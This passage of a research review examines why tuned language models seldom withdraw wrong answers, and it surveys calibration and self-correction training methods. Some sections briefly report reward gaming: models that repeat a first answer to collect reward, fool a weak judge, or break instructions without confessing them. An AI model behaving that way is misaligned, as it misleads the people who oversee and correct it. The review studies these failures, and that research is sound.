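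Part of the difference may come from the wording, because the request for a percentage or a label referred to "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other. The result also doesn't show that models are immune to pressure from users, because the user's message presented the answer neutrally rather than as the user's own belief.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also tested the base versions of the six models, but only for calibration. They first measured confidence from the probabilities of the answer options. The average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.06 in the base models, 0.19 in the tuned models without the chat format and 0.22 with it. Tuning therefore did most of the damage even when there was no assistant's message. When the researchers asked about each option in turn, the average errors were as follows:

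| Average ECE | Probability of "true" | Stated percentage | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Tuned, answer in the assistant's message | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Tuned, answer in the user's message | 0.19 | 0.43 | 0.24 |

Moving the answer to the user's message closed about half the gap between base and tuned models on the first measure and most or all of it on the other two. But the base models saw plain text with no roles, so the study can't show whether tuning creates a model's preference for its own answers or only strengthens it. Researchers could test this by giving a base model a written dialogue and changing which speaker gives the answer.

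The models also had no chance to change an answer. The earlier experiment by Kumaran and colleagues partly addresses this, since Gemma 3 switched much less often when it could see an answer presented as its own. The two studies suggest that a tuned model favors its own answers and is less likely to abandon them. But neither study varied the hedging, so the effect they found depends on who gave the answer, not on how confidently they phrased it.

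Models' preference for their own drafts may be small when a correction is easy to check. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) tested whether four models would accept corrections to their own drafts, using a program to confirm that each correction was good. Their acceptance rate differed by 5.1 percentage points from that of a model that hadn't written the draft, and the difference could be due to chance. The study was too small to rule out a gap as large as about 13 points.

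Interrupting a model may also reduce the influence of earlier text. In *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026), researchers inserted a user message into the reasoning of three reasoning models. Average scores over six benchmarks rose for all three, even when the message was empty or contained only the word "Turtle". An empty message contains no evidence and no expression of doubt. However, the most effective message was "Resolve this concisely", so some of the benefit may come from cutting short unproductive reasoning.

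### Commitment before the first word

A model can also commit to answering before it has written anything. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied how ten tuned models choose between answering a question and admitting that they can't. A model gives every possible next token a score, which it then converts into a probability. The researchers listed 17 tokens that usually begin an admission of ignorance, such as "Unfortunately" and "Unsure", and calculated

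$$\Delta=z_{\text{answer}}-z_{\text{abstain}}$$

Here *z*(abstain) is the highest score among the 17 tokens, and *z*(answer) is the highest score among all other tokens. If Δ is positive, the model leans towards answering. The sign of Δ matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases.

Δ is approximately a sum of contributions from the model's components, so the researchers could look for the ones that affected the decision most. These were about 5% of all components in a typical model. A model processes text through a series of layers, and the components that favoured answering tended to come earlier than those that favoured abstaining. The later components often lowered Δ, but not enough to make it negative.

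In one example, a passage about a Scottish election reported that many of Labour's key figures had lost their seats. The model was asked whose key figures had returned to parliament, but the passage didn't include that information. The components the researchers identified pushed strongly towards abstaining, with a total contribution of −5.22. But the rest of the model outweighed them, leaving Δ at +1.37, and the model replied that Labour's key figures did not return.

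To test whether these components really affect the decision, Nguyen and colleagues amplified their output by up to three times:

| | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| Components for answering amplified | 41.8% | 21.0% |
| Components for abstaining amplified | 19.7% | 41.5% |

The models still answered some unanswerable questions even under extreme amplification of the components for abstaining, whereas extreme amplification of the components for answering almost eliminated refusals.

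"Early" and "late" refer here to layers within a single calculation, not points in a conversation. The model makes this choice before writing its first word, so its own confident text can't be the cause. The study therefore helps explain how a model can fail to express doubt, but not why it fails to take back an answer later. It also included no base models, so it doesn't show whether tuning produced this arrangement.

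Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, did compare base and tuned models. They gave short factual questions to Qwen and Llama models with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters and looked at the first token of each answer. In one example, the right answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral, which has several accepted names. The model gave these names a total probability of 0.50, split mainly between "Saint" (0.24), "C" (0.13) and "St" (0.12). But "Mos", the beginning of a wrong answer, had 0.31, and the model gave that answer because the software always picked the most probable token.

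The researchers collected cases in which a model started with a wrong token even though it gave the right answer a probability of at least 0.2. The table shows the average probability of the wrong token.

| | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, base | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Qwen, tuned | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| Llama, base | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| Llama, tuned | 0.33 | 0.49 |

In the base models, the probability of the wrong token hardly depended on model size. In the tuned models, it rose steadily with size, so the largest ones made these mistakes with the most confidence. This fits earlier evidence that preference tuning with DPO makes a model overconfident, although Yeom and colleagues didn't separate the stages of tuning. The size comparison is also imperfect because the largest Qwen model belongs to an older generation than the others.

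These cases made up only 3–10% of the tuned models' wrong answers. The paper's headline figure is much higher, at 16–47%, and counts wrong answers where the model had given the right answer a probability of at least 0.2. But most of those answers began with the correct first token, as when a model writes "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith". A high probability for "Adam" doesn't show that "Adam Smith" was among the model's likely answers. Yeom and colleagues also didn't ask the models to reconsider, so their results don't show whether a more confident mistake is harder to undo.

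### Reasons to doubt a simple link

Like every language model of this kind, base models rely on earlier text, including text they wrote. Tuning could still change how much weight that text gets, and *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) offers some evidence that it does. The researchers added a wrong answer to the prompt, stated as fact, and looked for the attention heads (components that combine information from different tokens) that made Llama 3.1 8B follow it.

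Most of these heads already had the same role in the base model. Seven of the ten most influential heads in the early layers were the same before and after tuning, as were nine of the ten in the later layers. But the ten strongest early heads had more than twice as much effect in the tuned model (0.116 compared with 0.051), so tuning seems to have strengthened a tendency that pretraining had created. The wrong answer came from the prompt, though, so this may not hold for answers that the model itself gave.

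Uncertainty also explains retraction poorly. Yang and Jia found that internal uncertainty hardly predicted which wrong answers a model would take back, but their "belief" score did. There is no obvious reason to expect a model to retract an answer it internally treats as correct, even if the answer contains a hedge. Keeping doubt in the text doesn't reliably help either. When Lin and colleagues had models maintain a list of possible readings, the outputs contained more traces of rejected assumptions than with any other method they tried.

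Tuned models sometimes take back what they have written. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025), researchers inserted errors into models' solutions to mathematics problems and let the models continue. Every model tested recovered from some errors, including those whose developers hadn't advertised any self-correction training. One model, for example, pointed out that the problem gave a discount of 30%, not 50%. Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 3.3 70B recovered about as well as QwQ 32B Preview, a reasoning model, on one set of competition problems. Inserted errors may be easier to notice than a model's own mistakes, because the model would have been unlikely to write them. Still, these recoveries are hard to reconcile with a strong version of Phan's hypothesis, in which confident text is practically irreversible.

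Tuned models also give in to weak objections, which shouldn't happen so easily if confident text trapped them. In the experiments described earlier, Gemma 3 gave up answers it had fairly high confidence in after advice no more accurate than a coin toss, and GPT-5 changed its stated position in more than half of the debates.

The poor results when a clarification arrives late may have causes other than suppressed uncertainty, such as the position of a message in the conversation or neglect of the messages in the middle.

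The evidence therefore supports a weaker claim than the four steps. Tuning makes models more confident in their answers, and tuned models favor answers that seem to be their own. These effects could make them slower to revise. But none of these findings shows that the lack of hedging causes the failure to revise, and if it doesn't, teaching a model to hedge won't by itself teach it to withdraw a mistake.

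### The missing experiment

A direct test would measure whether each of three versions of the same model withdraws a wrong commitment: the base version, one with supervised fine-tuning, and one with preference tuning added. Nakkiran and colleagues used such a set, built on Mistral-7B, to study calibration.

In one task, modeled on Yang and Jia, each version of the model could continue a reply that begins with a wrong answer. In a second, modeled on Lin and colleagues, it could receive an ambiguous request, a first draft based on a wrong assumption, and a clarification from the user. The researchers would then check whether the revised draft still depended on the old assumption.

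All three versions would have to continue from the same drafts, because otherwise a difference in revision could come from a difference in what each model had written. Half of the drafts would contain a hedge, such as "I'm assuming this is a spreadsheet", and the other half would state the same assumption plainly. The table uses invented numbers to show the share of wrong assumptions a model would withdraw under each of three possible explanations.

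| | Supervised, hedged | Supervised, plain | Preference-tuned, hedged | Preference-tuned, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing hedges cause the problem | 40% | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Tuning makes plain statements harder to leave | 40% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Tuning reduces revision whatever the wording | 40% | 40% | 20% | 20% |

In the first row, the two versions respond identically to the same text, and the preference-tuned version does worse in ordinary use only because it writes fewer hedges. The second row is closest to Phan's hypothesis, since hedges matter only after preference tuning. In the third row, adding hedges wouldn't help.

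The drafts would also need to include correct assumptions, so that a model that abandons everything doesn't look like a good reviser. A hedge might work simply as a cue to check the answer. To test this, some drafts could contain a hedge about an unrelated detail. Presenting the draft as either the model's own or the user's would show how much of any effect comes from ownership.

Researchers have carried out parts of this. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues changed who appeared to give an answer, but only in tuned models and without measuring revision. Kim and colleagues inserted phrases of doubt, but only into base models' wrong solutions. Phan suggests starting replies with a hedge and comparing versions of a model from successive points in its training. These tests would measure entropy and made-up facts rather than retraction, and Phan acknowledges that the hedge changes the whole tone of the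 input as well as the model's certainty about the next token.

The base model's results would be the hardest of the three to interpret, because a failure to revise might only mean that the model did not treat the correction as one. Comparing the supervised and preference-tuned versions avoids much of this problem, since both have learned to respond to a user.

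## Can training restore doubt and teach withdrawal?

Training can restore much of the doubt that earlier tuning hid. Several methods bring a model's stated percentages, hedges or token probabilities closer to its real reliability, usually with little loss of accuracy. Other methods teach a model to fix a first attempt, report its own failures or delete text. Researchers have mostly developed these two groups of methods separately, so there is little evidence on whether a model with better-calibrated first answers is also more likely to retract them.

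### Correcting the reward

The reward models that Leng and colleagues tested in 2024 gave higher scores to answers stated with high confidence, whether or not the answers were good. The first of the two remedies they tried was to fine-tune the reward model on copies of the same answer that differed only in stated confidence, so that it scored the more confident copy higher if people had preferred the answer and the less confident copy higher if they had rejected it. On school mathematics, Llama 3's expected calibration error (ECE) was 6.44 percentage points lower with this reward model than after ordinary PPO, and its accuracy was 2.73 points higher.

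The second remedy leaves the reward model unchanged but removes the stated confidence before scoring the answer. If *r̂* is the score of the bare answer, *r̄* is a running average of recent scores and *s* is the stated confidence between 0 and 1, the reward is

$$r=\hat r+2(\hat r-\bar r)(s-0.5)$$

Suppose the running average is 2. An answer that scores 3 gets a reward of 3.8 at 90% confidence and 2.4 at 20%. An answer that scores 1 gets 0.2 at 90% and 1.6 at 20%, so higher confidence raises the reward only when the answer scores above the average.

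This removes the bias towards confidence, but it doesn't reward a model for honestly reporting an intermediate confidence such as 70%. The reward changes linearly with *s*, so a model maximizes its expected reward by claiming 100% if its answer's expected score is above average and 0% otherwise. Both remedies also rely on a reward model's score for an answer, which may not match whether the answer is true.

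Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, avoid both problems on questions with checkable answers. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), has the model reason, answer, analyse its uncertainty and state a confidence *q*. The reward is the usual 1 or 0 for correctness, *y*, minus the Brier penalty:

$$R=y-(q-y)^2$$

If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the average reward works out as

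$$E[R]=p-\bigl[(q-p)^2+p(1-p)\bigr]=p^2-(q-p)^2$$

The second term disappears when *q* = *p*, so the model gets the most reward for a given answer by stating its confidence accurately. The first term grows with *p*, so the model should still choose the answer most likely to be right. In the earlier example, where A is right 70% of the time and B 30%, the average reward is 0.49 for answering A at 70% confidence, 0.40 for answering A at 100%, and 0.09 for answering B at an accurate 30%.

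Some proper scoring rules would let the model gain by giving wrong answers on purpose. With log loss in place of the Brier penalty, an honest 50% guess would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence would earn 0. The Brier penalty prevents this because it never exceeds 1.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. The table also shows averages for six other tests that the model didn't train on.

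| | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Other tests: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary 1-or-0 reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Reward with the Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

After ordinary training, the expected calibration error (ECE) matched the share of wrong answers (37% on HotpotQA and 46% on unfamiliar tests), which suggests that the model gave nearly 100% confidence for every answer. The Brier penalty almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA but lowered accuracy by 0.9 points. On unfamiliar tests, it reduced the ECE from 0.46 to 0.21, which is still large.

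The ordinary model's token probabilities give some evidence on whether training removes doubt or hides it. They were far too high, with an ECE of 0.36, but they separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than the new model's stated percentages did (AUROC 0.72 against 0.69). Information about which answers were right had survived ordinary training, even though the model's stated percentages didn't reflect it. A later method, *RL-ARC* (2026), builds on the same idea and uses the confidence a model states during its reasoning as well as at the end.

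### A price for wrong answers

When a model states a percentage, the user has to decide whether the answer is good enough. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) train the model to make that decision. Their method, Reinforced Hesitation, turns the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed for benchmarks into a training reward, giving 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. The model should therefore answer only if its chance of being right is above λ/(1 + λ), which is 75% for λ = 3, 91% for λ = 10 and 99% for λ = 100.

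Simply telling a model the penalty for wrong answers does little to make it abstain. Mohamadi and colleagues gave 11 leading models questions in mathematics, medicine and science, stated a penalty of up to 100 points for a wrong answer, and allowed them to abstain. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of answers wrong. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 100, a model that gets 90% right and 10% wrong averages −9.1 points per question, much worse than if it never answered.

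Training had a much larger effect. On logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth, a small Qwen3 model trained without a penalty answered almost everything and got about 15% wrong. With λ = 1, wrong answers fell below 2%, and the model abstained on about 60% of hard puzzles but only 10% of easier ones. The results for competition mathematics, with a larger Qwen model, show the trade-off more clearly (the published rates imply the figures marked "about"):

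| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | almost 0% |
| λ = 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | about 6% |
| λ = 10 | about 63% | 2.75% | 34.4% |

Raising the penalty from zero to λ = 1 lowered the share of right answers by one percentage point and the share of wrong answers by about five. Raising it from λ = 1 to λ = 10 lowered right answers by about 25 points and wrong answers by only 3.5. The second increase is still worthwhile if an error is ten times as bad as a right answer is good, but most users would probably prefer the middle row.

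A severe penalty can also make training fail. With λ = 20, the puzzle model ended up abstaining on every puzzle, which scores 0. The model trained with λ = 10 would have scored 0.559 under the same penalty, so always abstaining wasn't the best available policy. The λ = 10 model nearly failed the same way. Its abstention rate on easy puzzles rose to 97% early in training before falling to about 10%.

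Each of these models has one fixed level of caution. Mohamadi and colleagues tried to train a single model that adjusted its caution to a penalty stated in the prompt, but its abstention rate varied by only 8 points, compared with 34 points across the separately trained models. They suggest using the separate models in sequence, so that a question goes to a less cautious model only if a more cautious one abstains. On the mathematics problems, this got 90.0% right with an average of 1.58 calls per question, while taking the most common of 16 answers got 91.1% right.

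### Putting hedges back

Reinforced Hesitation offers a choice between an answer and no answer. Hedges can express the levels in between, but only if they match the model's uncertainty. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, describe a method called Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, which creates training examples from the model's own answers:

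1. The model answers a question several times.
2. Software splits each answer into separate claims.
3. A second model checks how many of the other answers contradict each claim. The claim's confidence is the share that don't.
4. A fixed table, based on studies of how people understand such words, turns the confidence into a hedge.
5. Software combines the hedged claims into a new answer.

The researchers then fine-tune the model to imitate these answers. In the earlier drug question, six of the ten answers were G12C and four were G12D. Each G12C answer matches five of the other nine, so it gets a confidence of 56% and the hedge "likely". Each G12D answer matches three of the other nine, so it gets 33% and "somewhat doubtful". The model still gives the wrong answer four times out of ten, but now marks it as doubtful.

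Eikema and colleagues scored how closely the wording matched this confidence. A score of 1 means a perfect match, and 0.5 means the wording is unrelated to the confidence. OLMo 2 13B scored 0.52 before training, 0.58 when the prompt asked it to express uncertainty, and 0.78 after training. The trained model also scored 0.76 and 0.77 on two sets of questions it hadn't trained on. Accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 points. Creating the examples took 15 hours, and training took about 2.5 hours on one graphics processor.

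The new wording can be awkward. When asked who directed *Two of Us*, the original model named Bruce Beresford without hedging. The trained model replied that Bryan Elsley was unlikely to have directed it. This reply rightly signals doubt, but "I don't know" would have been more useful.

The hedges that Faithful Uncertainty Tuning teaches describe how much the model's sampled answers agree, not how likely they are to be true. The model would therefore mark as "certain" a misconception it always repeats, or a preference that reward training has pushed to 99%. The tuning changes how a model expresses its uncertainty but can't recover doubt that no longer shows up in its samples.

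### Restoring the probabilities

Two other methods adjust the probabilities themselves. In *Know When You're Wrong*, a study from Amazon, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) added a round of supervised fine-tuning after reinforcement learning, because supervised fine-tuning uses log loss, which favours accurate probabilities. They measured confidence as the probability of the chosen label or, for longer answers, the probability the model gave to "Yes" when asked whether its answer was correct. Starting from the released Qwen3-4B, they also tried more reinforcement learning and DPO on the same data.

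| Average over seven tasks | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| With supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| With more reinforcement learning | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| With DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

ECE fell in all three cases, but only supervised fine-tuning clearly improved how well confidence separated right from wrong answers. For the longer answers, the model trained on its own correct solutions. When the researchers instead used the solutions supplied with a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 92.5% to 83.1%. The training data covered all seven tasks, including practice at judging answers, so the average ECE of 0.034 may not carry over to unfamiliar questions. Because this confidence is a token probability, users won't see it unless the software displays it.

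Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, adjust the probabilities without retraining the model. They divide the scores behind the probabilities by a number τ, called a temperature, which they choose by comparing the tuned model with its base version on unlabelled questions. The division doesn't change which option scores highest, so the model's answers stay the same. On multiple-choice questions, the method reduced Llama 3.1 8B's ECE from 10.8% to 2.9%.

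The earlier calculation of how a reward changes probabilities shows why one number can be enough to correct them. With β = 0.1, dividing the log odds after training by 5.7 brings the three probabilities in that calculation's table back to about 60%, 70% and 86%, close to the original 60%, 70% and 90%.

### First answers and later ones

The main experiments on these six methods mostly measure one answer at a time. They don't test whether a model drops an assumption after a user's correction or retracts a claim it has already made. Xie and colleagues come closest, with a test in which the model first answered a trivia question without any documents. If its confidence was below a threshold, software retrieved documents, prompted the model again, and kept the answer with higher confidence.

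With a threshold of 0.7, the fine-tuned model gained 18.75 points of accuracy while retrieving documents for 58% of the questions, and retrieving them for every question gained 19.75 points. The released model's confidence was so close to 0 or 1 that it triggered retrieval for only 25–30% of questions across a wide range of thresholds. Better calibration therefore helped the software decide which answers to replace. But the second request didn't include the first answer, so the model never had to withdraw anything in its context.

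Calibration alone may not help models take back earlier answers. Yang and Jia found that uncertainty hardly predicted retraction. Kumaran found that stated confidence was a better predictor of whether a model would keep its answer than of whether the answer was right. RLCR ties stated confidence to correctness, but its reward doesn't depend on what the model does next.

The two models Damani and colleagues trained would make a good test because they share a base model and differ mainly in the reward. Researchers could give both the same wrong draft and the same correction, then compare how often each abandons the draft.

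### Practising a second attempt

The most direct way to teach revision is to reward it. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) does this with a method called SCoRe. The model attempts a problem, is told there might be an error in its solution, and tries again. The message doesn't reveal whether there is one.

Imitating good corrections was a poor way for models to learn to correct themselves. Models fine-tuned on examples of corrected solutions often made no changes on the second attempt. One got better at fixing a stored set of mistakes but worse at fixing the new mistakes it made as training changed it. Ordinary reinforcement learning also failed. The model learned to give its best answer first and then repeat it, because it could get full reward that way.

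SCoRe has two stages. In the first, the reward depends only on the second attempt, while a strong penalty keeps the first attempt close to what the original model would write. This forces the model to improve by changing its answer. In the second stage, both attempts earn 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and the second also earns a bonus:

$$b=\alpha(r_2-r_1)$$

Here *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the scores of the two attempts. With α = 2, for example, correcting a wrong answer adds 2 and making a right answer wrong subtracts 2. The total is 3 for a wrong answer followed by a right one, but 2 for two right answers, so a model could in principle gain by failing the first attempt on purpose. The results for mathematics show no sign of this, since first-attempt accuracy was 60.0% both with and without the bonus.

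The table shows results for Gemini 1.5 Flash on 500 competition-style problems. The last two columns are shares of all problems.

| | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Fine-tuned on corrections | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

Asking the original model to check its work lowered its accuracy by 11.2 points, while asking the SCoRe-trained model to do so raised its accuracy by 4.4 points. Of that 15.6-point difference, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and 1.2 from fixing more wrong answers. On these problems, SCoRe mainly taught the model to leave right answers alone. In a programming test with Gemini 1.0 Pro, it did more to help the model fix mistakes. The share of programs that went from wrong to right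 rose from 7.9% to 15.2%, and the share that went from right to wrong fell from 4.9% to 3.0%.

The method takes more computation than ordinary training because it needs two stages and two attempts at every problem. It also needs problems with checkable answers, so it can't be used on most unstated assumptions about what a user wants. Kumar and colleagues trained only one round of correction, always prompted by a message. A model that revises well when asked to look for errors may still not point them out unprompted.

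### Reporting on an answer afterwards

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to make a model report its own failures without changing the answer. After the model replies, the software sends it a message asking for a "confession". In the confession, the model lists every instruction and goal the answer should have met, reports whether the answer met each one, and names any uncertainties or difficult judgements.

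A separate reward model scores the confession on honesty alone, and that score does not affect the reward for the main answer. Admitting a failure therefore does not lower the model's reward, whereas in an ordinary reply the same admission could make the answer look worse. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way.

In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model labelled the sentences "(12)" and "(18)" but got the counts wrong, and the first sentence has only 11 words. In its confession, the model reported that it had failed this instruction.

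In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it in an average of 4.4% of cases. The percentage is of all cases, including those with no violation, so if the model had broken instructions half the time, it would have failed to confess about 9% of its violations.

In another test, the researchers deliberately used a weak judge that the model could fool. The model's main answers scored higher but became less accurate. Its confessions became more honest during the same training, even though the same weak judge scored them. OpenAI argues that this happened because it is usually easier to give a true account with evidence than to invent a coherent false one.

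Most missed confessions came from ambiguous instructions or from mistakes the model hadn't recognised. Unrecognised mistakes seriously limit how well confessions can reveal factual errors. A model that miscounts words on purpose can report doing so, but if a model's activations represent a wrong answer as correct, as Yang and Jia found for many unretracted answers, an honest confession may repeat the error.

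A confession resembles a retraction but doesn't withdraw anything by itself. The faulty letter stays unchanged, and the user learns of the problem only if the software shows them the confession or acts on it. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept and presents confessions as a monitoring tool. It describes them as one of several methods for getting models to follow its written policies, including the Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave.

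### Tokens that delete text

An ordinary chat model can only add text, but developers can give it a token that deletes text. *SequenceMatch* (2023) adds a backspace token to the model's vocabulary. If the model writes "spreadsheet" and then a backspace, the software removes "spreadsheet" and the model continues from the text before it.

Human writing contains no backspaces to imitate, so the model also has to train on text it has generated. Training begins with ordinary imitation and gradually gives more weight to a second objective that uses these generated sequences. Generating them makes training take more compute. A model that can delete any number of tokens is also hard to combine with standard RLHF, according to *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (2024).

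*Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* uses a simpler token that restarts the whole reply. The model produces this reset token if it has begun to write something harmful, and can do so only once per reply. The software discards everything up to the reset before showing the answer to the user. The replies written after a reset were almost always safe.

A reset hides the discarded text from the user, but the text stays in the model's context while it writes the new reply. In safety training this can help, because the harmful beginning shows what to avoid. If the discarded text contains a wrong assumption, it could cause the same contamination that Lin and colleagues found.

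Restarting is also wasteful if only one phrase is wrong. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) gives the example of a model that has written several pages before producing a toxic sentence. Its method goes back and replaces only the problematic passage. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) shortens the process further. The model labels the kind of violation, then produces a token that indicates how far to go back, so it doesn't have to repeat the faulty passage to identify it.

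All of these designs depend on the model producing the deletion token at the right moment. Harmful text is a relatively easy case, because developers can write a policy and have another model label the violations. But a mistaken guess about a user's file breaks no policy, and the text may look normal until the user says more.

### Models that can mask words again

Diffusion language models can write text out of order. As *NAVIRA* (2026) explains, a masked diffusion model starts with a sequence of blanks. At each step, it predicts which token belongs in each blank, and the software fills in some of them. The model then uses the filled positions to predict the rest.

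In the basic design, the model can't change a token after filling it in. It predicts the tokens within a step independently, so it might complete "The capital of ___ is ___" with "France" and "Rome", since each word is plausible on its own. Later predictions would then build on the error.

Re-masking lets the model turn doubtful words back into blanks and predict them again with more context. Researchers have found several ways to choose the words:

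- PRISM, a method that *NAVIRA* builds on, trains an extra part of the model to estimate the chance that each token is right, given the tokens around it.
- *Don't Settle Too Early* (2025) trains a diffusion model called RemeDi to score its own tokens, first with supervised examples and then with reinforcement learning. The paper reports the best results among open diffusion language models at the time.
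- Yao (2026), in *Remask, Don't Replace*, uses the probability the model already gives to each current token, so this method needs no extra training.

Yao also found that, with the same method for finding suspicious tokens, turning them back into blanks worked better than replacing them immediately. One likely reason is that a replacement can also be wrong and mislead later predictions, while a blank leaves the choice open. *Generalized Discrete Diffusion with Self-Correction* (2026) instead trains a model to replace tokens directly, because an extra masking step can slow generation. Yao's method works on existing models, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict.

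Re-masking comes closest to letting a model erase what it wrote, because it removes the faulty word from the model's input. But the scores measure how well each word fits its surroundings, so the method seems better suited to isolated slips than to a mistaken assumption that runs through the whole text. If a script consistently treats a log as a spreadsheet, for example, every line fits the others and would probably score well. Re-masking also requires a different kind of model from the usual chat assistant, and extra steps to predict the erased words again.

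### Erasing text and withdrawing a claim

Deletion and re-masking work best before the user has seen the text, because nobody has relied on the erased words and the change needs no explanation. If the software displays each word immediately, as many chat services do, the user may read a claim and then watch it vanish. To prevent this, the software has to hold the reply back until the model can no longer change it, which makes the user wait.

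Removing an answer from the transcript after the user has read it can do harm. The user may remember the claim or have already copied or acted on it, and won't know from its disappearance that it was wrong. To withdraw the answer, the model then has to say what the error was and what depended on it. Yang and Jia fine-tuned a model to do part of this. It learned to say that an answer it had just given was incorrect, but it didn't have to trace what else relied on that answer.

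In the file-cleaning example, a reset could have kept the spreadsheet script from reaching the user. If the user has already run the script and counted failed logins in its output, the model has to provide a corrected script and also say that the first script deleted repeated lines, so the count may be too low.

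## What can a system around the model do to withdraw commitments?

The software around a model can keep its own record of what a conversation relies on, remove entries from that record, and choose what the model sees when it writes the next reply. None of this changes the model's weights. Researchers have tried this approach with promises, stored facts, assumptions about a request, and chains of conclusions, and it has helped in small or artificial tests. But a language model usually has to fill in the record from the conversation, and it can misread the conversation.

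### Ask first, then rebuild

Lin and colleagues sketch a protocol for the failure they studied, in which an assistant patches work that rests on a rejected assumption. The software keeps a set *H* of possible readings of the request and a list *S* of open points. A point *s* goes on the list if settling it would change the output *y* by more than a threshold τ:

$$S=\{s:\mathrm{Impact}(s,y)>\tau\}$$

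The protocol then works as follows:

1. If the list contains anything, the assistant asks about the points that matter most and doesn't start the task.
2. If the list is empty, the assistant carries out the most probable reading.
3. When the user clarifies, the software deletes every reading that conflicts with the clarification and adds any new ones that it suggests.
4. The model writes a new output from the updated set and doesn't edit the old one.

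If *R* stands for the readings that the clarification rules out and *N* for the new ones it suggests, the third step removes *R* from the set and adds *N*:

$$H'=(H\setminus R)\cup N$$

If a user asks the assistant to "clean the file", the set of readings might include one where the file is a spreadsheet and one where it is a log. The assistant asks which it is, because the answer would change almost every line of the script. When the user says it is a server log, the software deletes the spreadsheet reading. It might also add two new readings, such as removing debug messages and masking personal data.

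The sketch leaves out important details, including how to estimate the effect of an open point and where to set the threshold. Its pseudocode also generates an answer immediately after a clarification, without checking whether it has raised a new question, as "server log" does here. The formula for rebuilding takes the whole dialogue as input, so any old draft stays in the model's context unless the software removes it. That could matter, since GPT-4o did much worse with a full list of requirements at the end of a conversation than with the same kind of list alone.

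Lin and colleagues tested parts of the protocol with prompts. In the rollback test, they told the model after the clarification to discard its earlier assumptions and start again from the clarified request. Success rose from 17.5% to 27.5%, and the contamination score fell from 0.100 to 0. If each version had 40 trials, which would fit these percentages, rollback produced four more successes. The model still failed almost three quarters of the tasks with no measured trace of the old assumption, so most of the remaining failures must have had another cause.

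A second test compared four ways of responding to an ambiguous request:

| | Committed to a wrong reading | Contamination |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 40.0% | 1.20 |
| List assumptions, then answer | 27.3% | 0.82 |
| Ask first | 0% | 0.40 |
| Ask first, then regenerate (two-phase) | 0% | 0 |

Asking first prevented wrong commitments but left some contamination, so the rebuilding step seems to help beyond asking alone. These figures are consistent with only ten or eleven trials per policy, and Lin and colleagues describe both tests as small checks of the mechanism rather than evidence that a prompt solves the problem.

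The tests also couldn't measure how often a model would waste the user's time with needless questions, because every task was ambiguous by design. In another of their experiments, a model told to ask when uncertain asked in every case. Many ordinary requests are clear enough without a question, so this habit would soon annoy users.

### Storing facts with their sources

When users describe their own files, it makes sense for a system to delete whatever their clarifications contradict. But a user who disputes a fact may be wrong, and a system that accepts every correction will then give up a true claim. *Truth for Believable AI* (Cochinescu, 2026) describes a software layer for deciding which corrections to accept.

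The layer stores each claim as a subject, an attribute and a value, together with a confidence and a source. The confidence is the lower of two numbers: the average probability of the answer's tokens, and the share of eight further samples that agree with the answer. Cochinescu calls the source the claim's provenance. Confidence and provenance together determine how the layer words the claim:

| Source of the claim | Confidence below 0.40 | 0.40 to 0.75 | 0.75 or above |
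|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own knowledge | Decline to answer | Strong doubt | Plain statement |
| A retrieved document | Strong doubt | Mild doubt | Plain statement |
| An inference from other claims | Decline to answer | Strong doubt | Mild doubt |
| The user | Strong doubt | Mild doubt | Mild doubt |

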